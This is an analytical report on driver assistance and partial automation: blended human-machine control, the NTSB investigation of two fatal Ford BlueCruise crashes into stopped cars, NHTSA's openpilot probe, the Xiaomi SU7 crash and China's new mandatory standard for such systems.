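The crate example suggests that a system should work out what the driver is trying to do before it blends the driver's control with its own. In *SAFe-Copilot*, a November 2025 paper from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues use a vision-language model to do this. They argue that a path halfway between two plans may be one that no driver would intend.

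Their software describes the driver's actions in words, such as "strong" braking or steering "to the left", and adds the car's speed, the driver's state and the automation's plan. OpenAI's o3 model receives this description with three camera frames covering one second. It infers the driver's intention, then chooses the driver's plan or the automation's, or proposes another. Conventional software turns the chosen plan into steering and braking.

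In one example, a driver steers left across a solid yellow line to get around an open car door while traffic approaches. The model identifies the reason for the manoeuvre and combines parts of the driver's and the automation's plans instead of averaging the two paths. In a second mode, the system prompts the driver for input when the automation's possible paths differ widely or keep changing from one frame to the next.

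The first test used a simulated driver whose plans were sometimes wrong. When half the plans were correct, the system accepted every correct plan, but about 12% of the plans it accepted were wrong. The paper also gives scores for a driver who is right 25% of the time, but those scores are possible only if the driver is right about 40% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 38 people, with an average age of 26.5, about 40 scenarios. Respondents agreed with the system's plan in 92% of cases, which appears to include the 6.6% of answers in which they had a better plan but found the system's acceptable. They found the system's plan unacceptable in another 5.3%.

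The survey measures whether a plan seems sensible to someone who has time to consider it. Respondents saw the same three frames and description as the model, and they also saw its answer, which may have influenced theirs. They did not have to steer, and they could not feel the car do something they hadn't asked for. A good plan can also arrive too late. Nguyen and colleagues report no response times, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 m a second, so it may hit the door before the model has approved a swerve.

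A driving simulation comes closer to a real test. Across 180 scenarios, adding human input and the language model to an automated driver reduced its collision rate from 46% to 39% and raised its average score from 44 to 56. But the comparison was with automation alone, so it doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of the human input. The researchers leave more extensive live tests with people to future work.

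### Who should have the last word

Abbink and colleagues argue that the driver should always be able to override the system. Drivers may understand a situation better than the system does, and both drivers and carmakers may not want software to choose between hitting a pedestrian and driving into a ditch. Drivers are also usually held responsible for what the car does, which is hard to justify if they cannot override the system.

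Drivers make mistakes too, which is the argument for a system that can refuse their input. In the Leeds speed-limiter trials, the people most inclined to speed were among those who overrode the limiter most, and in some Tesla crashes the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator.

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested both kinds of mistake. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect another two. The table shows the share of obstacles hit.

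| Arrangement | Both could detect it | Driver could not see it | System could not detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System takes over when it expects a collision | 1.5% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Haptic shared control | 0.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Driver switches automation on and off | 2.5% | 6.1% | 1.5% |

A driver or automation working alone hit every obstacle it couldn't detect, so each arrangement let one compensate for what the other missed. Haptic shared control had the fewest hits overall, but the overall differences between arrangements were not statistically significant. The 28.8% did differ significantly from the other two figures in its column. In the arrangement with that figure, the system steered forcefully, but the drivers' hands stayed on the wheel, and Bhardwaj and colleagues report that people were often unwilling to give up control. Drivers may have resisted a swerve when they saw no reason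 for it.

Disconnecting the steering wheel during the emergency would prevent such resistance. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) compared a disconnected wheel with stiff and soft connected wheels in a simulator study of 48 people. The stiff wheel led to significantly fewer collisions than the soft one when the automation was right and significantly more when it was wrong. Disconnecting the wheel did not significantly change how long it took to return control to the driver.

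Critics of shared control have used these results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into danger in the rest. They get 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected, 55 with the stiff wheel and 228 with the soft one. By these estimates, letting the driver override the system causes far more collisions than it prevents.

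But the estimate counts only real emergencies. At the opening calculation's rate of one hazard every 1,000 minutes, 1,000 hazards would take 60 million seconds of driving. If the system swerved needlessly in one second out of every million, it would do so 60 times, and a driver with a disconnected wheel could do nothing about it. If most of those swerves caused a crash, they would cancel out the 45 collisions avoided compared with the stiff wheel. The case for overruling the driver therefore depends on how rarely the system acts needlessly, which experiments with staged emergencies can't measure.

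How much authority software should have also depends on which control it overrides. Wrongly blocking the accelerator usually just leaves the car going slower, though that could be dangerous on a level crossing or halfway through overtaking. A steering error can put the car in front of a lorry. It would be reasonable to allow software to block a hard press of the accelerator towards a wall well before allowing it to override the driver's steering.

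## Supervised systems that hit stopped vehicles: Ford BlueCruise and openpilot

Unlike blended control, which keeps the driver's hands on the wheel, Ford's BlueCruise partial automation lets drivers take their hands off on approved motorways as long as they watch the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stopped cars at almost 120 km/h, eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved.

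*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the fullest account of both crashes. The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States and can recommend changes but not order them.

### San Antonio: one second of looking at the road

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E through San Antonio, Texas, following navigation directions to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of the motorway. The NTSB could not establish why it had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit for driving in Texas. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda would have been in view for about 400 m, or 12 seconds. A driver farther ahead noticed it and changed lanes. The Mach-E hit it at 120 km/h, slightly above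 the 113 km/h speed limit, and the Honda's driver died.

BlueCruise monitors where the driver is looking. It had alerted this driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. Within three seconds of the second alert, he was looking at the centre screen again. The car's record of his last five seconds shows three short looks at the road:

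| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

Assuming, as before, a 1.5-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², he had to notice the Honda at least 3.9 seconds before impact to stop in time, but he was looking at the screen then. If he had recognised the Honda as soon as he looked up, 3.6 seconds before impact, and braked, he would still have hit it, but at about 40 km/h. He might instead have steered round it. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

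### Philadelphia: eyes forward throughout

At 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving the Mach-E through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the posted speed limit had dropped from 89 to 72 km/h (55 to 45 mph). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 117 km/h (73 mph) and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died, one while standing beside the cars and the other while getting out.

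A curve and a slight crest restricted the view to about 160 m, which is five seconds at the Mach-E's speed and nearly eight at the speed limit. An attentive driver at the Mach-E's speed would have needed about 120 m to stop. However, another car had just swerved round the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of the five seconds.

BlueCruise had alerted this driver once for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the road and classified her as attentive with high confidence. A photograph taken by the monitoring camera two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object that resembles a phone.

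The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol at the time was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 Newsday reported that the case had no trial date.

### How much the automation contributed

In both cases, the NTSB gives the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It attributes this failure to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to the effects of alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened. The car's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash. The car's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run that fast contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

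The evidence of distraction in San Antonio is strong, but the evidence of overreliance is less direct. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, and a driver with that much alcohol in her blood might have hit the Elantra without any automation. Investigators never obtained her phone, so they inferred that she was using it from the photograph and her lack of response.

There is still good reason to think the automation mattered. A driver who looks away for five seconds while steering by hand will often drift out of the lane, which forces them to look back. Lane centring prevents the drift, so a driver can look away repeatedly before anything goes wrong.

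### Why the cars did not brake

Three functions in a Mach-E could have responded: adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking and the forward collision warning.

Ford programmed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the restriction doesn't apply when BlueCruise is following a car that brakes to a halt. The Honda and the Elantra had stopped before the Mach-Es reached them.

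Emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it requires a combined radar and camera confidence score of 5, the highest on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a score of 0. The software requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the module that would have recorded a warning saved no data from the crash, and the driver didn't remember hearing one.

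Radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from bridges, signs and barriers because they all approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar. If the software misclassifies one of these structures as a car, the vehicle brakes needlessly in fast traffic. Suppose a driver covers 20,000 km of motorway a year and passes a bridge or overhead sign every kilometre. If the software misclassified only one in 10,000 as a stopped car, the vehicle would brake needlessly twice a year. Many drivers probably encounter a stopped car in a motorway lane less than twice a year.

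A camera can recognise a car by its shape, but the software has to work out from the images whether the car is moving. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 120 km/h has a car 150 m ahead that appears 20 pixels wide. Over the next half second, the car's image grows by about 2.5 pixels if it is stopped and about 0.4 pixels if it is doing 100 km/h. The software has to detect that two-pixel difference, possibly at night and through a dirty windscreen.

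The longer the software waits for a clearer image, the less distance the car has left to brake. Cruise control normally slows a car gently, and at 3 m/s² a car travelling at 120 km/h needs 185 m to stop. Hard braking takes only 79 m, but the software requires a higher-confidence detection before it brakes hard.

Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current radar-and-camera braking systems to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The owner's manual, however, states that the warning and emergency braking work up to the car's top speed. It cautions that they may miss vehicles without tail lights at night but never mentions the cruise control's cut-off for stationary vehicles, so even a driver who had read the whole manual would have had reason to trust the car too much.

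Good test results could add to that trust. The 2022 Mach-E did well in crash-avoidance tests by three safety organisations, but none of them tested it approaching a stopped vehicle at more than 80 km/h.

Even late braking could have saved lives. NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 119 km/h would hit a stopped vehicle at about 63 km/h if it began braking hard 45 m away. According to a study it cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower one. The US braking rule would not guarantee this reduction in speed, because above 100 km/h it requires the car to brake but doesn't specify by how much.

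### How the monitoring camera works

BlueCruise also has a hands-on mode, which checks the driver's gaze and whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. The hands-free mode checks only gaze once it is running.

Checking for hands on the wheel is a weak safeguard. The first reminder comes after 15 seconds without force on the wheel, and a car at 120 km/h travels 500 m in that time. A driver can also pass the check without paying attention. The Philadelphia driver's forearms were resting on the wheel, which might have been enough to pass. But hands on the wheel are at least a second sign that someone is ready to drive. Without them, the system has only a camera's estimate of where the driver is looking.

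That camera sits on top of the steering column and films the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen, the instruments or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only while the gaze is on the windscreen, and starts a timer when the gaze leaves it.

| Stage | What the car does |
|---|---|
| After 5 seconds | Shows a message and sounds a chime, or shows only the message if the driver is looking at the instruments |
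| After 8 seconds | Adds the chime for a driver who is still looking at the instruments |
| If the driver still looks away | Sounds a continuous alert and adds one the driver can feel |
| If the driver never looks back | Brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines |

Looking at the windscreen for 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and keep repeating this, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert. The driver in the San Antonio crash looked away for 80% of the last five seconds before impact, yet the software classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Each of his looks at the screen was also shorter than the two-second limit in NHTSA's guidelines.

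Under the reset rule, even a low rate of camera errors can also delay many alerts. Suppose the software checks the driver's gaze five times a second and, when the driver is looking elsewhere, wrongly records 1% of the checks as looks at the windscreen. If those errors were independent, at least one would delay the alert in 22% of five-second looks away (1 − 0.99²⁵).

A system would measure inattention better by adding up the time a driver spends looking away. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. An alert triggered by a total of 10 seconds looking away in any 30 would have come no later than the second actual alert, which sounded eight seconds before impact. But he had already looked up after one alert and then gone back to the screen. To change the outcome, the system would probably also have had to keep alerting him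 until he had watched the road for a few seconds.

### What the camera cannot see

The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but not how far away they are focusing. A phone held at the top of the steering wheel is in almost the same direction as the road.

NTSB tested this in another Mach-E, with a driver sitting in the same position as the woman in Philadelphia. When he looked directly at a phone held above the wheel, either upright or sideways, the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. It correctly recognised when he looked at the dashboard just below the windscreen, so the problem was not simply inaccuracy. The camera, which points at the driver's face from the steering column, can't see objects between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A second camera higher in the cabin could cover that space.

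The monitor doesn't check for drunkenness or drowsiness either. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from the way a person steers, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

### Looking at the road and still not reacting

A driver who looks at the road only briefly may still miss a stopped car. In a simulator experiment by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, which NTSB cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked up from a task inside the car. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. The participants were driving manually, so the experiment doesn't show how much slower a supervising driver would be.

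People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. In one laboratory study, half the driving clips contained a hazard, and people could detect hazards with 80% accuracy from less than half a second of video. In another, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people who saw the clips briefly missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

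Drivers see that a car ahead has stopped mainly by how quickly it grows in their view. The Honda's image would have grown by about an eighth during the San Antonio driver's look at the road 3.6 seconds before impact. It would have grown by a third during his next look, a much more noticeable change, but that look began only 1.6 seconds before impact, too late for him to react and brake.

An alert can make a driver look up, but it doesn't identify the hazard, and a complacent driver may not search for long.

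### How the safety ratings treat monitoring

IIHS rates partial automation on its safeguards, not on how well the car avoids a crash. Under its criteria, a system should monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly and slow the car if the driver doesn't respond. It should also not run if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off emergency braking.

IIHS gave 11 of the 14 systems it rated in March 2024 its lowest grade, "poor". They included BlueCruise, Ford's hands-on system, and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, as Quartz reported. BlueCruise clearly fails at least one of the criteria, because it keeps running when the driver has switched off emergency braking. (Both drivers had left it on.)

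Euro NCAP, a European car-safety testing organisation, assesses braking and steering as well as safeguards. To earn its top safety ratings, a car must have a camera-based monitor that detects repeated short looks away from the road, the pattern Ford's system missed in San Antonio. Requiring only a camera would not address that weakness.

Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol for assisted driving also includes *cut-out* tests, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle two or three seconds away, much as the swerving car may have done in Philadelphia. But the tests are run at no more than 90 km/h and the revealed vehicle is moving, so a car could pass them and still hit a stationary vehicle at 117 km/h. According to NTSB, Euro NCAP has not run these tests on any Mach-E, so BlueCruise has no result on the test that most resembles the Philadelphia crash.

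### Ford's response and NHTSA's investigation

The NTSB recommended that Ford count short distractions cumulatively over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. It also wants BlueCruise to limit speeding and to run only when emergency braking is on.

The last recommendation comes from the Philadelphia crash. Ford's cruise control has an optional speed-limit function, but drivers can set it to go up to 20 mph (32 km/h) over the limit, and BlueCruise works without it. The map in the Philadelphia car still had the normal limit of 55 mph, so unless the camera had read the roadworks signs, the function would have allowed up to 75 mph. The car was travelling at 72 mph, and its records don't show whether the function was on.

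The NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that limits inattention and misuse. It also asked NHTSA to require that vehicles record what the automation was doing before a crash and automatically report crashes to the manufacturer. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, from the driver's post on an online forum.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". NTSB's findings are consistent with that statement, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a system can work as designed and still be unsafe. Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary cars and the monitor to reset after 0.2 seconds.

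NHTSA, which can order a recall, began its own investigation of BlueCruise in 2024. After the two crashes, it asked Ford for technical details and records of other incidents, according to Automotive Dive. By 31 March 2026 it had not reached a decision. Reuters reported that the agency had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review NTSB's recommendations.

### openpilot: automation as an add-on

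Ford supplies BlueCruise in its own cars, but drivers can also buy partial automation from comma.ai, which the hacker George Hotz founded in 2015. Its $999 comma four, a windscreen device with cameras and a computer, runs open-source software called openpilot.

The device plugs into the car's electronic network. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature, openpilot reads the car's speed, steering angle and cruise-control status, then sends commands through the car's existing controls. On some models it handles both steering and speed, while on others it only steers and the factory cruise control does the braking. Two cars with the same device may therefore react differently to the same stopped lorry.

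NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026, covering about 30,000 devices from three generations. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the investigation followed five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured eleven. NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

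In the one fatal crash with public details, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car in Louisiana in February 2026. The police car was stopped in the left lane with its lights flashing while officers dealt with another accident. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

Comma.ai had not replied to TechCrunch's request for comment. Its only known response to this crash is its report to NHTSA, where Lambert found the statement that the device "appears to have been running 3rd party" software. The software was FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot maintained by others. If the modifications caused the failure, comma.ai has a reasonable defence. But the official version has a similar weakness. Comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the same lane may affect openpilot's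 cruise control, and that openpilot limits how hard it can brake.

The limit on braking prevents a software error from causing a violent stop, but the system has to detect a stopped vehicle much sooner as a result. A car travelling at 110 km/h needs 67 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s² and 133 m at half that rate. Any harder braking has to come from the driver or the car's own emergency braking.

Openpilot also uses a camera to check for distraction and drowsiness, and comma.ai tells drivers to be ready to take over immediately. NHTSA contrasts such warnings with the company's marketing promises of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can "drive for hours without intervention".

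The investigation is at an early stage. NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in several of the crashes but, as 汽车商业评论 points out, a device can be on without controlling the car. On models where the factory cruise control does the braking, openpilot may not have caused the failure to brake. Five crashes among 30,000 devices aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far people drove with openpilot engaged or whether NHTSA knows of every crash.

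### What US law can require of an add-on

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their products meet federal safety standards, instead of getting type approval from the government. No federal standard covers partial automation, so neither BlueCruise nor openpilot had to pass a government test before going on sale.

But NHTSA can act after a sale. Federal law defines motor vehicle equipment broadly enough to include accessories and additions to a car, so the agency can demand information from the maker of an add-on, investigate the product and order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The agency doesn't have to show that the product broke a standard. When NHTSA sent questions about comma.ai's first product in 2016, Hotz cancelled it and soon released the software for anyone to use.

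Openpilot's open-source code would make a recall harder. Comma.ai could correct its own software, but owners can install versions written by other people. It is unclear whether a volunteer who gives away code counts as a manufacturer. The company could block modified software on its devices, but that would remove a feature that attracts many of its customers.

A separate rule bars manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment that a federal standard requires. It does not apply to owners who alter their own cars, and comma.ai advertises that owners can install its device themselves in 15 minutes. Once emergency braking becomes mandatory, a repair shop that disabled it while fitting an add-on would break this rule, but an owner who did so would not.

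The law is less clear about a phone app that watches the road and only gives advice. NHTSA treats a product as an accessory if a substantial part of its expected use involves operating or maintaining a vehicle and ordinary motorists are its main users. A collision-warning app fits that description much better than a general chatbot that someone consults while driving. In 2016 the agency proposed voluntary guidelines on distraction from phones and apps but never adopted them.

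No federal standard specifies how many hazards such an app must detect or how many false alarms it may give. NHTSA could try to recall an app with a dangerous defect, but the developer could argue that the driver was free to ignore the advice. That argument would be weaker if the app distracted the driver or had led people to assume there was no hazard when it gave no warning. The Federal Trade Commission can act against false safety claims, and many states restrict holding or touching a phone while driving, but neither measure involves testing the quality of the advice.

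The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists changes to how NHTSA evaluates automated vehicles among the options for Congress. Unless such a law also covered advisory assistants, a developer could still release a collision-warning app without first showing that it warns drivers in time.

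## The Xiaomi SU7 crash and China's rules for assisted driving

In the two Ford crashes, the cars neither braked nor warned their drivers in time. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 in the Chinese province of Anhui did warn its driver and start to slow down, and she took over about a second later. The car still hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire, killing all three people inside.

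The three were students travelling from Hubei to a recruitment exam for public-sector jobs, according to the Chinese newspaper report *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025). The driver was using NOA (Navigate on Autopilot), partial automation that follows a navigation route. Jiemian, a Chinese news site, reports that roadworks had closed part of the motorway and traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway.

### What Xiaomi's log shows

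Xiaomi published a summary of the car's log three days after the crash. The fullest version is in a newspaper article by 孙 and 张 (2025), *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA starts, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert about an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, with the wheel turned 22° left and the brake pedal 31% down |
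| 22:44:26 | Wheel turned 1° right, brake pedal 38% down |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Car starts an automatic emergency call |

This account comes entirely from Xiaomi. Police opened an investigation, and Xiaomi sent a team to help them recover and analyse the data. On 7 April 2025, Shangguan News reported that the police had not yet published any findings. Xiaomi had an interest in the result, because its log records the driver as being in control at the moment of impact. In *小米SU7事故后* (南方都市报, 2025), people in the industry said that the driver is responsible at Level 2, but that the rules did not settle who is to blame when a system asks the driver to take over and the driver cannot respond in time.

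The log records times only in whole seconds, so the driver may have taken over almost immediately or nearly two seconds after the alert. It doesn't show where she was looking. In the 17 minutes before the obstacle alert, it lists one alert for distraction and then, almost eight minutes before the crash, one for having her hands off the wheel. She may have been attentive for most of that time, or the monitoring may have missed many lapses.

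### How much time a takeover needs

Shangguan News estimates that the driver had two to four seconds. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* puts the car about 64 m from the obstacle when the alert came. A car slowing evenly from 116 to 97 km/h covers 64 m in 2.2 seconds, so if the distance is right, she had close to the low end of that estimate. But 64 m is also almost exactly the distance a car covers in two seconds at 116 km/h, so the newspaper may have calculated it from the log. In that case, the distance doesn't independently confirm the timing.

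TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) compares the time available with an average response time of 2.3 seconds, which it attributes to NHTSA. That average is for drivers who received an urgent alert when there was no external threat. The table applies this average and some other response times to the crash, assuming braking at 7 m/s². It leaves out any slowing by NOA before the driver responds.

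| Driver's response time | Distance needed to stop from 116 km/h | Warning needed before impact | Impact speed if the alert comes at 64 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 74 m | 2.3 s | 43 km/h |
| 1 s | 106 m | 3.3 s | 88 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 122 m | 3.8 s | 103 km/h |
| 2.3 s | 148 m | 4.6 s | 116 km/h |
| 5 s | 235 m | 7.3 s | 116 km/h |

A driver with the average response time would have reached the barrier before touching the brake. The SU7's driver probably reacted faster than average, and braking harder might have reduced the impact speed by only about another 9 km/h. On these figures, even a driver who braked hard at the instant of the alert would have hit the barrier.

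Steering might have worked, but the driver first had to understand that the road ahead was closed, find the opening to the other carriageway and judge whether the car could get through it at that speed. The 2.3-second average doesn't include time for those decisions. Many drivers also take longer than the average, so a warning timed to it would come too late for them, especially if they had just looked back at the road.

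A driver who anticipates a problem can act much sooner, but few ordinary drivers know a system's weaknesses as well as a professional tester does. Shangguan News describes one tester, Kang Lin, whose car was driving itself at 90 km/h towards a damaged "slow" sign ringed with flashing red lights. Kang guessed that the system would mistake the sign for a red traffic light and had a foot over the accelerator before the car braked.

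Drivers can still get an earlier warning from road signs. Within days of the crash, motorway signs in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang were telling drivers to switch off assisted driving before roadworks, according to the news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (2025). A sign 1 km before the works would give a driver travelling at 116 km/h 31 seconds to take over, but only if the driver reads and acts on it.

### Why emergency braking did not help

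The SU7 had automatic emergency braking, but *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* reports that it did not activate. Xiaomi said publicly that the system does not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals. NOA did detect an obstacle, so the car's sensors picked up something that its emergency braking was not designed to act on.

The log also doesn't show whether the takeover made the car slow down more or less quickly, because it records the position of the brake pedal but not the deceleration. If the speed fell from 116 to 97 km/h in 2.2 seconds, the average deceleration was about 2.4 m/s², a third of the rate in hard braking. A system could keep braking after a takeover until the driver brakes harder than it does, so that a hesitant press of the pedal wouldn't weaken the braking.

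### Updates, advertising and names

Some of China's controls on assisted driving predate the crash. On 25 February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the market regulator (SAMR) jointly issued a notice on approvals, recalls and remote software updates. The notice covers cars with combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for partial automation, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. A consultation draft of the notice proposed making the technical details of a model's assistance and update functions part of its type approval, which would let regulators check whether the cars leaving the factory matched what they had approved.

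After the crash, the government also limited how carmakers could name and advertise these systems and how they could run beta tests, in which customers try unfinished software. The newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily) had criticised marketing phrases such as "hands-off driving" and "AI chauffeur". The electric-vehicle news site EVMagz reports that when the ministry proposed a mandatory standard, it listed inconsistent terminology as one of its safety concerns.

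Advertising rules can do little about complacency in drivers who have used NOA for months without trouble.

### A mandatory standard

The standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. MIIT announced it on 2 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Since the start of the year, 70% of new passenger cars in China had come with combined driver assistance, and more than 30% of new cars had navigation-assisted driving such as NOA. A model that fails a mandatory standard cannot get type approval, so the standard applies before a car goes on sale, whereas NHTSA can act against partial automation only afterwards.

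The crash did not prompt the standard, as the drafters' explanatory notes date the first discussions to January 2024, more than a year before the crash. The drafters wrote the first complete version in April 2025, a month after the crash. SESEC's *Call for Comments on National Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance System* records a public consultation from 17 September to 15 November. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) reports a seven-day public comment period on a second version, from 16 to 22 April 2026.

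The standard covers basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes track tests, road tests and document checks. The categories and start date match those in the September 2025 draft, *Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system*. The official announcement does not give test speeds or alert timings, so the details below come from the draft and may differ from the final text.

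The draft applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. It allows the two basic kinds of system only on motorways and urban expressways. Navigation-assisted systems may also work on other roads if they pass extra tests, such as stopping at a red light and giving way at a roundabout.

### Cones, boxes and overturned cars

The draft has 46 track tests, and testers repeat 16 of them in darkness if the system works at night. In many of the tests, the car travels at the highest speed the driver can set. The obstacles include an overturned car lying across the lane and a brown cardboard box half a metre wide.

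In the first part of the roadworks test, the car passes signs for roadworks and a lane closure, and testers record its speed 150 m beyond the second sign. In the main run, the car starts at that speed and approaches a row of cones blocking the road. The system has to stay on and avoid the cones, for example by braking or changing lanes. Slowing down for the signs makes the main run easier. A car that did not slow down and detected the cones only 64 m away at 120 km/h would have to brake at 8.7 m/s² to stop in time, more than the 7 m/s² assumed above.

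An annex adds a night-time test in which roadworks divert traffic, much as they did in Anhui. The test is mainly meant to check the safety measures that the manufacturer has described for such situations.

Another test resembles the crash in Philadelphia. The car ahead moves out of the lane three seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, and the car under test has to avoid that vehicle. This is harder than Euro NCAP's version, in which the revealed vehicle is moving. The explanatory notes allow a car to pass if its emergency braking prevents the collision, and at motorway speeds a Mach-E could pass only that way.

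Each track test requires only one run, so a system that avoids the cones half the time has a one-in-four chance of passing both by day and at night. The number of tests partly makes up for the lack of repeat runs. A system that had to pass all 62 runs, with a 98% chance of passing each, would have only a 29% chance of passing them all. The draft also requires 72 hours of driving on public roads for each of the two road categories in which the system works.

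### Watching the driver and locking the system

The draft also requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. For navigation-assisted systems, it sets these limits, counted from the moment the driver's attention or grip lapses:

| Lapse | First alert | Stronger alert | Order to take control | Car starts to stop by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off, eyes on the road | 10 s | 20 s | Not required | 30 s |
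| Eyes off the road, hands on | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 23 s |

At 120 km/h, a car travels 767 m in 23 seconds. China's draft would not let a system suppress the hands-on prompt, so it would rule out hands-free driving like BlueCruise's, which UN rules permit on motorways.

The car must lock the driver out of the system for at least 30 minutes after any of the following:

- it has had to start stopping by itself because the driver did not respond
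- it has ordered the driver to take control twice
- it has given three of the stronger alerts within 30 minutes

These rules would probably not have affected the driver in Anhui, whose log shows only two alerts. They apply within one ignition cycle, so a driver might be able to clear earlier alerts by stopping and restarting the car.

The draft's gaze rules share a weakness with Ford's. An alert can end once the driver has looked back at the road for 0.2 seconds, and there is no limit on the total time spent looking away in short glances. The tests are also easy for a camera, because the testers close their eyes instead of looking at a phone and are not allowed to wear glasses, hats or masks or have noticeable facial hair. A monitor that passes could still classify a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road, as BlueCruise's monitor did.

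Other rules deal with drivers who don't know what the system can do. Every time the car starts, it must use biometrics or an account login to check that the driver has completed training. At least every 30 days, the driver must also confirm having read and understood the instructions. These checks could matter when people share a car. Shine's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reports that the SU7's driver was not its registered owner. But a driver could pass the login check with a borrowed password, or confirm having read and understood the instructions without understanding them.

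The system also may not start unless the driver is wearing a seat belt, emergency braking is on and the data recorder is ready.

### The recorder and the industry's comments

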